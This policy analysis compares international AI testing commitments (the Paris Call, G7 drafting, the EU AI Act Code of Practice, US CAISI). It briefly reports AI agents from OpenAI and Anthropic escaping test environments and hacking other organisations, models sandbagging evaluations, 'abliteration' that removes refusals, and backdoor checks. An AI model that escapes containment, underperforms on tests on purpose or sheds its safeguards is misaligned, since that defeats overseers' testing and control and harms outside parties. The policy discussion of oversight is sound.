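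The signatories then "agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of our evaluations in a standardized format". They would also create a public repository, which "could encompass" red-teaming protocols, benchmarking tools, risk assessments and stress-test results. This is the most practical idea in the texts covered here. If every report stated the number of attempts, the token budget, the tools and whether the safeguards were on, a reader could work out why AISI and Irregular reached such different findings on GPT-6 Astra.

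Nobody has the job of deciding which results are "non-sensitive", so a developer could call a result sensitive when it is merely embarrassing. The signatories also left open what the standard format would contain and who would run the repository. "Our evaluations" might cover the internal tests of the companies that signed, or only the tests that they and the governments choose to treat as joint work.

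All the signatories commit to ensuring "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards", with "credible, competent and independent third-party evaluation", and the commitment is not qualified by "where appropriate". But it covers only standards that national authorities have established or recognised, so a developer in a country without any has no standards to comply with.

Further down, developers make a weaker promise of their own, to support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". The first qualifier is defensible, since a small update doesn't need months of work by outside experts. The second is harder to defend, because a company that currently gives outsiders a week with a finished product could keep the promise without changing anything.

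Developers also commit to disclosing their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, without a similar qualifier. They promise fail-safe mechanisms to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use. That limit matters for companies that publish model weights, because they can't shut down copies that others have downloaded. The developers also acknowledge the danger of "abliteration", in which a user alters an open model so that it stops refusing harmful requests. Testing the model with its safeguards on would reveal little about the risk from an altered copy.

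The signatories began to address incidents, a problem the G7 chair's statement had left open. They recognised the value of a common way to classify incidents, and of sharing timely information on serious cyber and AI control incidents. They did not promise a system for this, but spoke of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". Policy makers made a firmer commitment to offer confidential channels through which company employees can raise concerns without fear of retaliation.

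None of these promises has a date. There are also no shared risk limits, as Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, and the French AI safety group CeSIA said the declaration lacked teeth. Macron said on X that he had obtained commitments from everyone on evaluating the risks of the most advanced models independently and publicly. But the developers had qualified their promise of independent evaluation, and some participants had signed nothing. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, for example, joined the discussions, but the United States did not sign.

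One word varies between the official versions. The French and Dutch governments list "verification" among the areas where participants saw an urgent need for results. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) has the same sentence without that word, perhaps because the Canadian page reproduces a slightly earlier draft. The difference has little practical effect, because the sentence describes a consensus and commits nobody to anything, but verification is a sensitive subject because it means checking whether others have kept their promises.

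### Who signed the Paris Call

Six states signed on the first day: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Canada and France were the only G7 members among them. The ten companies that signed with them were Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. The Canadian government's list also has four civil society signatories, including LawZero, computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's AI safety organisation. Google, Meta and China did not sign.

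The Dutch list, published on 10 November, also includes Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, which would bring the total to nine states, four of them G7 members. The British signature would matter most for testing, because AISI has some of the most detailed results to put into a shared repository.

Japan's position is less clear. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi took part in the meeting and called for closer international cooperation, as the headline of *Takaichi Seeks Int'l AI Cooperation at France-Hosted Meeting* (2026) suggests. But Ziegler (2026), in *Japans Premierministerin fordert mehr KI‑Sicherheit, stimmt internationelen Regeln aber nicht zu*, reported on 11 November that she had not signed the closing document. The most likely explanation is that Ziegler relied on the first-day list and Japan endorsed the text shortly afterwards, since the declaration was open to new signatories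 and the Canadian government said it was updating its list. A government's list is also usually better evidence than a news report, but the Dutch list leaves out Sakana AI, a Japanese company on the first-day list, so its compiler may have made a mistake with the Japanese entries.

Germany, Italy and the EU appear on neither list. Merz and von der Leyen had signed the September call, so they are unlikely to object in principle to common standards or independent evaluation. France was absent from the September call at launch but later hosted a declaration that credits the call with helping to lay "the groundwork for concrete cooperation".

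### Do smaller groups agree on more?

The table compares the government texts with the companies' commitments from Seoul. For the two 2026 calls, it uses the lists published at launch and marks the later Dutch additions to the Paris Call.

| Text | Who signed | G7 states | Most specific content on evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU–US roadmap, December 2022 | The EU and the United States | The US; France, Germany and Italy through the EU | Shared terms, and a planned hub of metrics and methods |
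| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | All seven | Developers are responsible for testing; governments will build policies that include testing tools |
| Companies' commitments, Seoul, May 2024 | 16 companies | None (companies only) | Each company sets thresholds and publishes a framework by the next summit |
| Ministers' statement, Seoul, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | All seven | Work on proposals for shared risk thresholds |
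| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | About 60 countries and organisations | All except the UK and the US | None |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | Nearly 90 countries and organisations | All seven | Takes note of a voluntary collection of tools and benchmarks |
| Call for Control, September 2026 | 20 countries and the Commission president | Canada, Germany | Calls for mandatory testing before release, and access for independent evaluators |
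| Paris Call, November 2026 | Six states and ten companies at first | Canada, France; then Japan and the UK on the Dutch list | A common framework, findings in a standard format, a public repository |

Smaller groups have often been more specific. The two parties to the transatlantic roadmap gave experts a programme of work, while the 60 or 90 signatories of the later summit texts agreed on almost nothing about testing. Bletchley is the clearest comparison because the host, place and subject were the same on both days. When the group shrank from 28 countries to ten, without China, governments moved from discussing developers' responsibilities to discussing their own part in the tests.

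But a group's size alone is a poor guide to how specific its statement will be. In Seoul, ministers from 27 countries were more precise about thresholds than the leaders of ten of those countries had been the day before. The G7 has only seven members, yet its ministers in Montréal only recognised a questionnaire. There is also evidence against the simplest explanation based on membership, which is that the United States keeps these texts vague. The 2025 Paris statement contained nothing specific on testing even though the United States did not sign it, and the Seoul ministers' text, which the United States did sign, included a plan for thresholds.

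How signatures are gathered seems to matter more. At a summit, the host usually wants every government present to sign, so the wording has to suit the most reluctant one. Finland and Norway could leave reluctant governments out, and a leader who disliked the word "mandatory" could decline to sign. This made the wording stronger, but several of the countries where it would matter most did not sign, including the United States and China, the two leading AI powers. Most of the signatories could not make a leading developer do anything before a release. The EU is the main exception, since it has legal powers over companies that sell there.

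Leaders were also firmer when asking companies to act than when companies signed alongside them. In September they called on companies to accept mandatory testing. Two months later, companies were among the signatories of the Paris Call, and the matching promise used the word "appropriate" twice. But the Paris Call includes a promise, though a hedged one, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, which control access to the models that a tester would most want to see, so the September text isn't necessarily better. The companies' presence doesn't fully explain the hedging, because many of the same developers had accepted thresholds and a deadline in Seoul.

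Canada is the only G7 member listed for both 2026 calls, and Italy and the United States are listed for neither. A G7 text that repeated the Paris Call would need Germany, Italy and the United States to accept wording they had not signed, even if the Dutch list is right about Japan and the UK. A text that repeated the September call would need five governments to do so.

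## How is a G7 statement drafted and negotiated?

The presidency writes the first draft of a G7 statement, and officials from the other members negotiate it line by line. The text is usually nearly finished by the time ministers or leaders meet to approve it. The G7 doesn't vote, so any member can keep a sentence out. A presidency that can't get everyone's agreement, or doesn't need it, can shorten the text, split it by subject or publish it in its own name. Almost all of this happens in private, and the few drafts that have become public show very little about how governments bargained over AI testing.

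### Who writes the first draft

Each leader has a personal representative, known as a sherpa, who negotiates the leaders' texts. Boehm, Canada's sherpa for the 2018 Charlevoix summit, describes the process in *The value of the G7* (2019). On the sherpa's advice, the host leader picks the year's themes, usually looking for ones that also matter at home, decides how many ministerial meetings to hold, and judges which earlier initiatives still need attention. Justin Trudeau put AI on the Charlevoix agenda as part of a theme about the future of work. A host who sees AI mainly as a jobs issue probably won't start with a draft about dangerous capabilities.

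Senior officials in the relevant ministries organise the work on ministerial texts. France held a press conference on 3 February 2026 about the priorities of its finance and digital tracks, according to the timeline in G7 Research Group's *The Road to France's 2026 G7 Evian Summit* (2026). The digital ministers issued their Paris declaration on 29 May, so most of the negotiating probably happened in less than four months.

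The host writes the first draft of a G7 statement, or "holds the pen", as Argitis (2018) wrote in *A Guide to the G-7 Communique* after John Kirton, director of the G7 Research Group, explained the process to Bloomberg. The other members then debate and approve every clause. The host still has an advantage, because it chooses the initial text and the others have to ask for changes.

Drafters usually start from earlier commitments. The ministers based their AI text at Montréal in December 2025 on what leaders had promised at Kananaskis that June, according to *Results of the G7 Industry, Digital and Technology Ministerial Meeting* (2025), published by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, which attended. The leaders had concentrated on adoption, and the ministers did the same. A member that wanted a passage on testing frontier models would have had to introduce a new subject,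 which is harder than strengthening an existing sentence.

Leaders normally work from a draft by their sherpas, which some of them find frustrating. At Biarritz in 2019, Emmanuel Macron, a former sherpa, instead started from "a blank sheet of paper", Agence Europe reported, and wrote the final declaration with the other leaders in a closing session of a little over an hour. This can work for a page of broad political positions, but it would be a poor way to write evaluation criteria, because few leaders could settle technical details such as how many tokens a model may use in a test in so little time.

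### Working groups and square brackets

The first draft goes to officials who specialise in the subject. France's 2019 presidency had about 34 negotiating groups, by Boehm's count, covering subjects from food security to sanctions on North Korea. In ordinary diplomatic practice, each delegation sends written comments on the draft, and the presidency combines them in a new version. The American request in the talks on urban warfare to replace "ensure" with "strengthen" or "promote" was one such comment.

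Where members disagree, the drafters put the disputed words in square brackets. An invented sentence shows how this works:

> We [will] [encourage our institutes to] test advanced AI models for cyber risks [before release].

The first two brackets contain rival wordings, because one delegation wants governments to promise the tests and another wants them only to encourage the tests. The last bracket contains words that at least one delegation has not accepted. Officials then try to remove the brackets one at a time by accepting the words, replacing them or deleting them. If they delete "before release", the sentence still makes sense, so nobody outside the negotiations can tell that the words were there.

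Delegations also have to get wording approved at home. In 2018 the United States and Japan didn't sign the Ocean Plastics Charter, a side agreement at Charlevoix. According to Boehm, Japan had too little time to consult its industry about quotas and targets, while American agencies disagreed among themselves and there were perhaps ideological differences too. A precise promise on AI testing would probably run into the same difficulty. A delegation could agree immediately to "recognise the importance" of evaluation, but before promising tests with a model's safeguards turned off it would need to ask its testing institute, several ministries and probably the developers.

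### The last rounds

Deputies or senior officials usually settle what the experts can't. For leaders' texts, the sherpas do this, with help from "sous-sherpas" and more junior officials whom ThePrint's *World dysfunction is taking the 'group' out of the G-20 summit* calls "yaks". According to an older paper from the G7 Research Group, the sherpas produce language for the leaders' statement at their third meeting of the year, and decide which countries will pay how much at their fourth, on the eve of the summit.

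The timetable can slip, and at Charlevoix the sherpas were still negotiating during the summit's first night. At a foreign ministers' meeting, diplomats agreed on the text before the ministers approved it. Deccan Herald reported that Washington had set red lines on Ukraine and wanted tougher language on China, and that the final draft left out a two-state solution for Israelis and Palestinians, which earlier drafts had stressed was important. Reporters knew about the deletion only because they had seen or heard about the earlier drafts.

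Officials sometimes keep the substance of a passage but drop a disputed word. In 2026 the sherpas' teams implied climate impacts and solutions without naming climate change, according to the British Foreign Policy Group. Negotiators could do the same with AI, for example by writing "reliability" when a government dislikes the word "safety". A word search of the final texts may therefore miss some of what members agreed on.

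In the last step, the members adopt the statement by consensus, which means that none of them still objects. Boehm thinks this gives the G7 one strong voice, but admits that a single uncooperative member can block what all the others want. A member can also try to withdraw afterwards, as Donald Trump did on Twitter after the Charlevoix summit documents were out.

### What the OECD and outside groups contribute

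The OECD isn't a G7 member, but it takes part in much of the work. At Montréal its official role was "knowledge partner". Boehm credits it with useful studies of economic trends and the future of work. The G7 ministers noted in Paris that it also supports the Hiroshima reporting framework through the Global Partnership on AI. OECD staff can influence the evidence drafters start with, but they can't block any of the wording.

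The Montréal declaration shows how the OECD's work gets into a G7 text. In 2025 Canada, Japan and the OECD held an expert workshop and a high-level roundtable on AI and privacy-enhancing technologies, which let people use data while revealing less of it. The G7 ministers cited these events and recognised a need for initiatives that help people understand the technologies, such as an OECD repository. Testing institutes could do something similar by running a joint exercise before a ministerial meeting, which would give the presidency something specific to cite in its draft.

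Outside groups have official channels too. Canada's 2018 presidency supported seven "engagement groups", for business, labour, women, youth, science, think tanks and civil society. It also posted policy papers online for comment. Academics and other governments replied, and Boehm notes that trolls did too. In 2026, about 50 think tanks took part in Think7 (2026), which covered AI among other subjects.

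The technology industry has its own group, TECH7, whose joint declaration was signed by nine trade associations, including Japan's JEITA, Germany's Bitkom and techUK (TECH7, 2026). The declaration is dated 28 May, one day before the ministers issued theirs, and by then officials had probably finished most of the ministers' text. An association that wanted a particular phrase included would have done better to approach its own ministry months earlier. In the clearest example here of companies affecting an outcome, the Ocean Plastics Charter, industry worked through a national government.

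A match between industry's requests and a final G7 text is weak evidence of industry influence. TECHNATION's *TECH7 2025 Joint Declaration* (2025) listed faster AI adoption among its six priorities, and adoption dominated the Montréal text, but the leaders had already chosen that subject in June.

At Évian in June 2026, the heads of AI companies had more direct access to the leaders than engagement groups normally do. G7 leaders had met private-sector representatives in a formal summit session only once before, with internet executives at Deauville in 2011 (Kirton, 2026, *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance*). The Policy Center for the New South described the companies as "quasi-diplomatic players". The executives met the leaders over lunch on 17 June, the last day of the summit, probably too late to change much in the leaders' statements. But in one of those statements, the leaders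 asked finance ministers to coordinate their further talks on AI with technology companies, so executives may have more influence on what happens next.

### Choosing a form

A presidency can use alternatives to a single long communiqué that every member accepts in full. The main ones differ in who is responsible for the wording.

| Form | Who stands behind it | Example | What a reader can conclude |
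|---|---|---|---|
| Joint communiqué or declaration | Every member | Paris digital ministers, May 2026 | No member objected to any sentence |
| Joint text that admits a difference | Every member, apart from the stated difference | Charlevoix communiqué, 2018, on climate | Where members disagreed |
| Separate statements by subject | Every member, for each joint statement | Évian, 2026 | Members agreed on these subjects |
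| Text for willing members | Those that sign | Ocean Plastics Charter, 2018 | The signatories agreed; the others may have objected or run out of time |
| Chair's statement | The presidency | Digital ministers' meeting, October 2026 | The presidency was willing to publish it |

A shorter communiqué is often the easiest option. Members can leave out a disputed subject, or write that "national circumstances" lead them to different policies. Argitis calls this "communique lite" and says it isn't uncommon. For AI testing, a phrase like "national circumstances" could let members agree on how to report results while each keeps its own thresholds.

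Separate statements keep a dispute on one subject from blocking agreement on the others. For this reason, Canada negotiated seven agreements in advance in 2018, including a common vision for AI, because nobody knew whether the communiqué would survive. Separate statements don't necessarily mean that members have fallen out. France also used them at Évian, where a senior French official told reporters that informal talks had helped win every member's endorsement, including Trump's, of a joint statement on geopolitics, AP reported. Separate statements also make it easier for guests to join. Egypt, Kenya and South Korea supported the G7 leaders' statement on growth, which contains the passage on AI.

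A chair's statement gives the host the most freedom, because the chair decides what to put in and, as Argitis stresses, what to leave out. It can be a sign of trouble, as at Charlevoix, where Canada kept one in its "back pocket" in case the talks failed, but it is often routine. At five summits in a row, from 2002 to 2006, the host leader summarised the discussion in place of a negotiated communiqué (Koch, 2017, *Have the G7 or G8 Leaders Ever Agreed Not to Issue a Communiqué?*). The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2025) used a chairs' statement to report on ordinary work such as training and secure product design.

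A statement's label doesn't show whether anyone negotiated its wording. During the 2025 summit, IISD's *Inside the G7* (2025) expected Canada to replace the communiqué with short chair's statements. It warned that these could range from texts all members had endorsed to ones other leaders had seen only briefly. But the AI text came out in the leaders' names.

The October 2026 statement on frontier models is therefore weak evidence of a dispute. The same group of ministers had agreed on a full declaration in May, and the October meeting was an online follow-up. Based on the published account, France may have wanted a joint text and failed to get one, or it may have decided that a follow-up meeting didn't justify another round of negotiation.

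In the Japanese translation that 春夏冬 summarised, only the French presidency recognises that the opportunities and risks of frontier models are global by nature. Ministers and other representatives "discussed" what developers could do, and members "were able to consider" ways to coordinate. None of these phrases commits a member to the conclusion that follows it. If a joint declaration had said "we recognise", it would have bound all the members politically, if only slightly.

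### The Montréal draft

Working copies are rarely public, but Japan's communications ministry has one of the Montréal declaration on its website. Every line is numbered, and the only square brackets are in the opening paragraph, where the G7 ministers "welcomed [the Republic of Korea] as invited guests".

The copy has no label showing its stage, but it is almost certainly a near-final draft. It already has the date of adoption, 9 December 2025, and only a guest's name is still in brackets. The drafters may have been waiting to confirm South Korea's attendance or may have forgotten to remove the brackets. The ministry's results page offers an English "original" of the declaration, so the ministry may have posted the working copy by mistake.

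The AI paragraphs of this draft have the same wording as those of the adopted declaration on the Canadian government's site, including the sentences on trust in AI, the Hiroshima reporting framework and the OECD's guidance for readers. The Canadian version drops the brackets around South Korea but keeps the plural "guests", although there was only one. Japan's Digital Agency later posted a formatted copy in which the G7 ministers welcome South Korea as an "invited guest".

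The draft shows that members had settled the AI wording before someone made this copy, but not how they settled it. A delegation might have asked in the autumn for a paragraph on testing frontier models and lost the argument. It is just as possible that nobody asked. Only an earlier draft, with brackets around more substantive text than the mention of a guest, could show which.

### What the press reported about the Évian drafts

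Journalists sometimes get hold of drafts before a meeting ends. In May 2025 Reuters (2025) passed on a Bloomberg report about a draft finance ministers' communiqué, with quotations on economic imbalances and fair competition. Such reports usually quote only the phrases that seem newsworthy, so they are a poor substitute for the draft itself.

A draft from Évian reached the press on 15 June 2026, the day the summit opened. Two second-hand accounts give roughly the same phrase. Briefs (2026) quoted leaders as planning to weigh the "potential risks arising from AI, notably in the financial sector". *G7 plans to discuss AI and financial risks and strengthen regulatory coordination* (GMT8 Press, 2026), citing foreign media, gave the wording as "especially in the financial sector" and added that the draft largely avoided controversial issues.

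The adopted version reads "including in the financial sector". If the accounts quoted the draft correctly, negotiators replaced "notably" with "including" during the summit, which makes finance one example among several instead of singling it out. The leaders also asked ministers to consider productivity and labour markets. Negotiators may have added this late, but the accounts quote only part of the sentence, so the words may already have been in the draft. Neither account mentions a proposal on testing models.

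On 17 June, News On Japan's *All of Prime Minister Takaichi's Proposals Included in G7 Statement* relayed a Japanese broadcaster's report that another leaked draft contained everything Japan's prime minister had proposed on energy and minerals. The adopted growth statement includes two of those proposals, a 90-day target for oil reserves and a reference to a Japanese-led energy partnership in Asia. This is decent evidence that a member can get its own wording into a text. However, governments like to see such stories in their national press, and officials have less reason to tell reporters about proposals that were left out.

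Press accounts can be imprecise even about a finished text. iTnews wrote that leaders would task officials with "assessing" how frontier models could affect financial stability. The leaders asked finance ministers and central bank governors to "further discuss" the opportunities and risks, which is a weaker request. Leaders also discussed a "trusted partners" scheme for access to American models at the same summit, but it isn't in the growth statement.

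### What stays hidden

The G7 has no secretariat to keep and publish its drafts. The final texts are easy to find in the G7 Research Group's archive, but governments mostly keep the earlier drafts to themselves. Former sherpas disclose a few details years later, but they tend to write about famous arguments over climate and trade. Boehm says almost nothing about how negotiators settled the wording of the 2018 AI text.

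In May 2026 the digital ministers promised to "initiate discussions" on comparing risk assessment frameworks. The adopted wording would be the same whether France proposed it and met no resistance, or proposed common test methods and had to settle for it after three weeks of negotiation. The difference matters because a more ambitious presidency could get a stronger text next time in the first case, but would run into the same objections in the second.

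The same goes for the missing reference to nuclear weapons in the 2026 texts and the return of loss of control in October. The published documents don't show who chose to make each change or what they got in return. A government's public positions on AI can suggest which sentences it would have resisted, but can't show that it did resist them.

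## What does the European Union want?

The EU already has a binding law that obliges developers to test their most capable models, so its main aim in a joint text is probably wording that fits this law and gives companies no excuse to ignore it. For this reason the EU often asks for more than other governments would, but it also has a reason to resist precise wording that differs from its own. Since June 2026, when an American order cut Europeans off from two of Anthropic's models, EU leaders have worried about access to frontier models as well as about testing them.

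### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act covers general-purpose models and puts extra duties on providers whose models carry "systemic risk". The legal definition, quoted in Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, requires that the risk be specific to very powerful models, affect the EU market significantly, and be able to spread widely through products built on those models. As a first check, the law presumes systemic risk in any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

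That threshold is easy to apply but will quickly become outdated. The independent experts who led the drafting of the EU's testing code assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. In a statement accompanying the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years. They wanted the European Commission, the EU's executive, to update the threshold and to consider others based on capability.

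According to activeMind.legal's *Article 55*, providers must evaluate their models using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", which includes adversarial testing such as red-teaming. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models.

The article doesn't name any protocol, so it is as vague about test conditions as the G7's code of conduct. But in the EU a regulator can ask a company how it tested its model, and fine it if the answer is bad enough.

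### How the Code of Practice turns this into testing

The Commission published a Code of Practice in July 2025 to help companies comply with the Act. The code is voluntary, and companies may show that they comply in another way. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the Safety and Security chapter the clearest account to date of how the EU expects frontier developers to test their models. The chapter covers all six parts of common criteria but leaves much open.

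| Part | What the Act and the Code say | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Which models | Those above 10²⁵ operations, by presumption | Whether and when to move the line |
| Which risks | Always four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; cyber offence; harmful manipulation | Further risks, which each company has to look for |
| Which methods | State-of-the-art tests and elicitation | The tasks, attempts and token budgets |
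| Which thresholds | Measurable risk tiers; no release if the risk is unacceptable | Where each company sets its tiers |
| What to report, to whom | Results and test methods, to the AI Office before release | What other governments get to see |
| Who tests, with what access | The company and independent evaluators, with safeguards off where appropriate | Which evaluators; exceptions for some models |

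The most useful provisions concern test conditions. Testers must try at least as hard to draw out a model's abilities as likely misusers would, and must guard against sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly. They should also have enough time, and the drafters suggest at least 20 business days for most risks.

In its report to the AI Office, the company must explain how it elicited the model's abilities and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The samples give an official some chance of telling whether a low score came from a weak model or a broken test.

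The thresholds are weaker because each company defines its own tiers, as the developers at Seoul did. The company must still justify its tiers to the AI Office and allow a safety margin.

A company can also do without outside evaluators if its model is no riskier than an earlier one, or if it searched early and found nobody qualified. The second exception could matter a lot, because there are very few qualified evaluators, according to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026).

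Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the whole Code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta signed none of it. Christoph notes that companies that stay out can expect more information requests, so they have some incentive to join.

### What the Commission can enforce

Companies had these duties for a year before the Commission could enforce them. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents and, if those aren't enough, to evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access that may extend to source code. It can order a provider to reduce a risk or, in the most extreme case, to withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026). Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

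Christoph also notes that if a provider offers commitments during talks about a systemic risk, the Commission can make them legally binding. A company might, for example, offer to run a particular set of tests before each release. If the Commission made that offer binding, the commitment would be enforceable and more specific than anything the G7 has issued.

The latest amendments leave all this in place. The Digital Omnibus, which the EU finalised in summer 2026, postponed the rules for "high-risk" AI systems to 2 December 2027, and to August 2028 for those inside regulated products. It also banned systems that generate non-consensual sexual images or child abuse material, from 2 December 2026. The high-risk rules are separate from the duties on frontier models, which the AI Office began enforcing on schedule (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency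 requirements*, 2026).

By late August the Commission had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies in the US, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). Its first big case may concern OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other organisations. Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office judged insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

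*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that formal proceedings could open in December or be delayed until January. The Commission said on the record only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies.

The Act exempts research, and both incidents happened during testing, so some lawyers think they fall outside the Commission's authority. The Commission has a decent counterargument, because Article 55 requires providers to assess risks from "the development" of a model as well as from its sale and use. If the lawyers are right, the EU can require a company to test its models but can do little when a test goes wrong.

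The AI Office is also short of testers. It had 145 staff in July, 38 of them in its AI safety team, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). The Commission has asked for 38 more, subject to the 2027 budget. The Code's chairs compared the office unfavourably with AISI, which recruited leading experts although it "does not even have regulation to enforce". The EU can demand access to a model but has less practice than the British at using such access, so it would gain a lot from shared results.

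### What this implies for a joint text

The EU's aims in a G7 negotiation can be inferred fairly directly from its law, though no leaked draft shows what its negotiators asked for. Its first aim is probably wording compatible with that law. Advanced models must be evaluated before they reach the EU market, as Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said in July in *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen*. The EU would therefore give up nothing by joining a promise to test models before release.

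A precise commitment could still cause problems for the EU. If the G7 agreed to test only models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, that would be a big advance on its existing texts. But it would leave out models that the EU regulates, and the developers of those models could cite the agreement in a dispute. The EU would have less reason to object if the Commission raised its own threshold, as the Code's chairs suggested.

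EU negotiators would also want a wide list of risks. The Code's four risks include nuclear harm and manipulation, which are missing from the dangerous capabilities in the G7's 2026 texts. The G7 moved closer to the EU's list in October, when it restored loss of control. Manipulation is probably the hardest of the four to add, because it is difficult to measure and touches on arguments about political speech.

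The EU also has an obvious interest in a role for the European standards bodies ETSI and CEN-CENELEC, which the French chair named in October, because somebody has to write the "standardised protocols" the Act refers to. The EU doesn't need these bodies to write all of them, since under the Code companies may be able to rely on international standards that cover the same subjects.

The EU's last aim is to keep out wording that would undercut enforcement, especially the word "voluntary". The October chair's statement described developers' cooperation with testers as voluntary, but some of that cooperation is compulsory in the EU. A G7 text can't change the Act, but a company under investigation could cite one as evidence that governments were content with what it had done. The wording "Developers should give evaluators access, in accordance with applicable law" would avoid this problem, and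 a government with no such law could also sign it.

### Does the EU always ask for more?

The EU's reputation for always wanting more rules is partly accurate. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen signed the September call for mandatory testing. At the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July, the EU asked for an independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026).

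At Évian, however, von der Leyen mostly asked for partnership. She said the United States and the EU had to be strong partners on AI, and that citizens and companies should be able to use the best models safely, according to B.T.'s *G7-ledere lover tættere samarbejde om kunstig intelligens* (2026). She also wanted the two sides to speed up the use of advanced AI in industry and health care while keeping the most powerful models trustworthy and safe, according to DPA's *G7 leaders seek common ground on AI access and safeguards* (2026).

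In her State of the Union speech on 16 September, she called for international collaboration on testing and evaluating frontier models. She also said she would invite the main labs to discuss "how we can support ongoing industry efforts to pace the frontier", according to The News International's *EU steps up AI safety push with frontier labs talks* (2026). Supporting the industry's own efforts is a modest goal, given that the EU has the regulatory power to order a recall.

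Competitiveness is one reason for the mildness. Von der Leyen told French employers in August that AI was "an economic and technological battle" and that Europe had to turn its industry, researchers and data into an economic advantage (The National, 2026). The Omnibus delays also suggest a concern for competitiveness. In June the EU and Germany also joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on supply chains for chips and AI.

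Europe's dependence on American models is probably the stronger reason. Shortly before Évian, the US government barred non-Americans from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company suspended access for all customers. Zach Meyers of CERRE, a Brussels think tank, said such a cut-off could leave Europe "in an extremely vulnerable position", according to ABC News' *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (2026).

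The order also exposed a limit of EU law. The Commission's leverage comes from controlling a large market, which helps little if Washington stops the sale. This gives the EU a reason to trade, for instance by accepting softer language on testing in return for firmer language on access. Nothing public shows that it has done so, but Virkkunen said in her July remarks that models with strong cyber abilities must be safe and that Europeans must have access to them.

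Germany, France and Italy differ more in emphasis than in law, because the same Act applies in all three and the Commission itself enforces the rules on general-purpose models. At Évian, President Macron called for international regulation and said that several democracies would start building a platform for common AI standards. Chancellor Merz stressed the need to engage with Washington so that the benefits of AI stay accessible to all countries.

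Merz signed the September call for mandatory testing and Macron was not on its launch list, so it is too simple to call France the regulator and Germany the pragmatist. Italy was on neither that list nor the Paris Call's, and its position is harder to determine.

### Is the EU exporting its rules?

A developer usually builds one model for the whole world, so tests that the EU requires tend to affect what everyone else gets. Critics say that common criteria based on the Code would go further, by giving other countries rules they had no part in writing. The Trump administration already objects to the EU's digital rules more generally. The Code's chairs wrote that the safety chapter could be a "starting point for global standards".

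The EU's defenders can reply that the Code draws on more than European views. Its drafters took international approaches into account when they chose the four risks, and revised the text after comments from developers. Most of the leading American companies then signed it. The four risks also overlap heavily with those listed in the G7's 2023 code. Christoph adds that if EU enforcement produces useful information about models, regulators elsewhere can build on it.

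This reply is convincing on methods, because a rule that testers must report how they elicited a model's abilities would help any government, whatever it did about the results. It is less convincing on consent, because a company that refuses to sign the Code must still obey the Act to sell in Europe. However, G7 members could adopt the Code's test conditions and reporting without its legal duties. The EU would then get results it could use in enforcement, and the United States and Japan would not have to pass an AI Act.

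## What does the United States want?

The United States wants its own agencies to test frontier models for national security dangers and American technical standards to spread abroad. It doesn't want other governments to gain a say over American companies, but it will sign G7 texts on AI that don't risk this. Most leading developers are American, so Washington can usually get models and test results without a joint text. In June 2026 it went further and cut foreigners off from two of Anthropic's models.

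### From a safety institute to CAISI

Under President Joe Biden, the American position was fairly close to the other G7 members'. In July 2023 seven leading companies promised the White House that they would have their models tested before release, partly by outsiders. Biden's executive order that October imposed testing and reporting requirements on developers, according to the law firm Linklaters. The Commerce Department set up an AI Safety Institute, which signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024. That November the United States hosted the Network's first meeting in San Francisco.

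Biden's officials also wanted to keep the best models away from rivals. In January 2025 they published a rule on exporting advanced chips and storing model weights abroad. It sorted countries into three groups and placed almost no restrictions on a small set of close allies, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Donald Trump's administration dropped the rule before it took effect.

Trump also revoked Biden's executive order, and the next month the United States refused to sign the Paris summit statement. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off", and he complained about foreign governments "tightening the screws" on American technology companies. The statement contained no specific promise on testing frontier models, so the United States seems to have objected to what such statements might lead to.

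In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained in the department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". But CAISI kept much of the institute's work. It makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified tests for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It also checks rival countries' models for backdoors and other covert behaviour.

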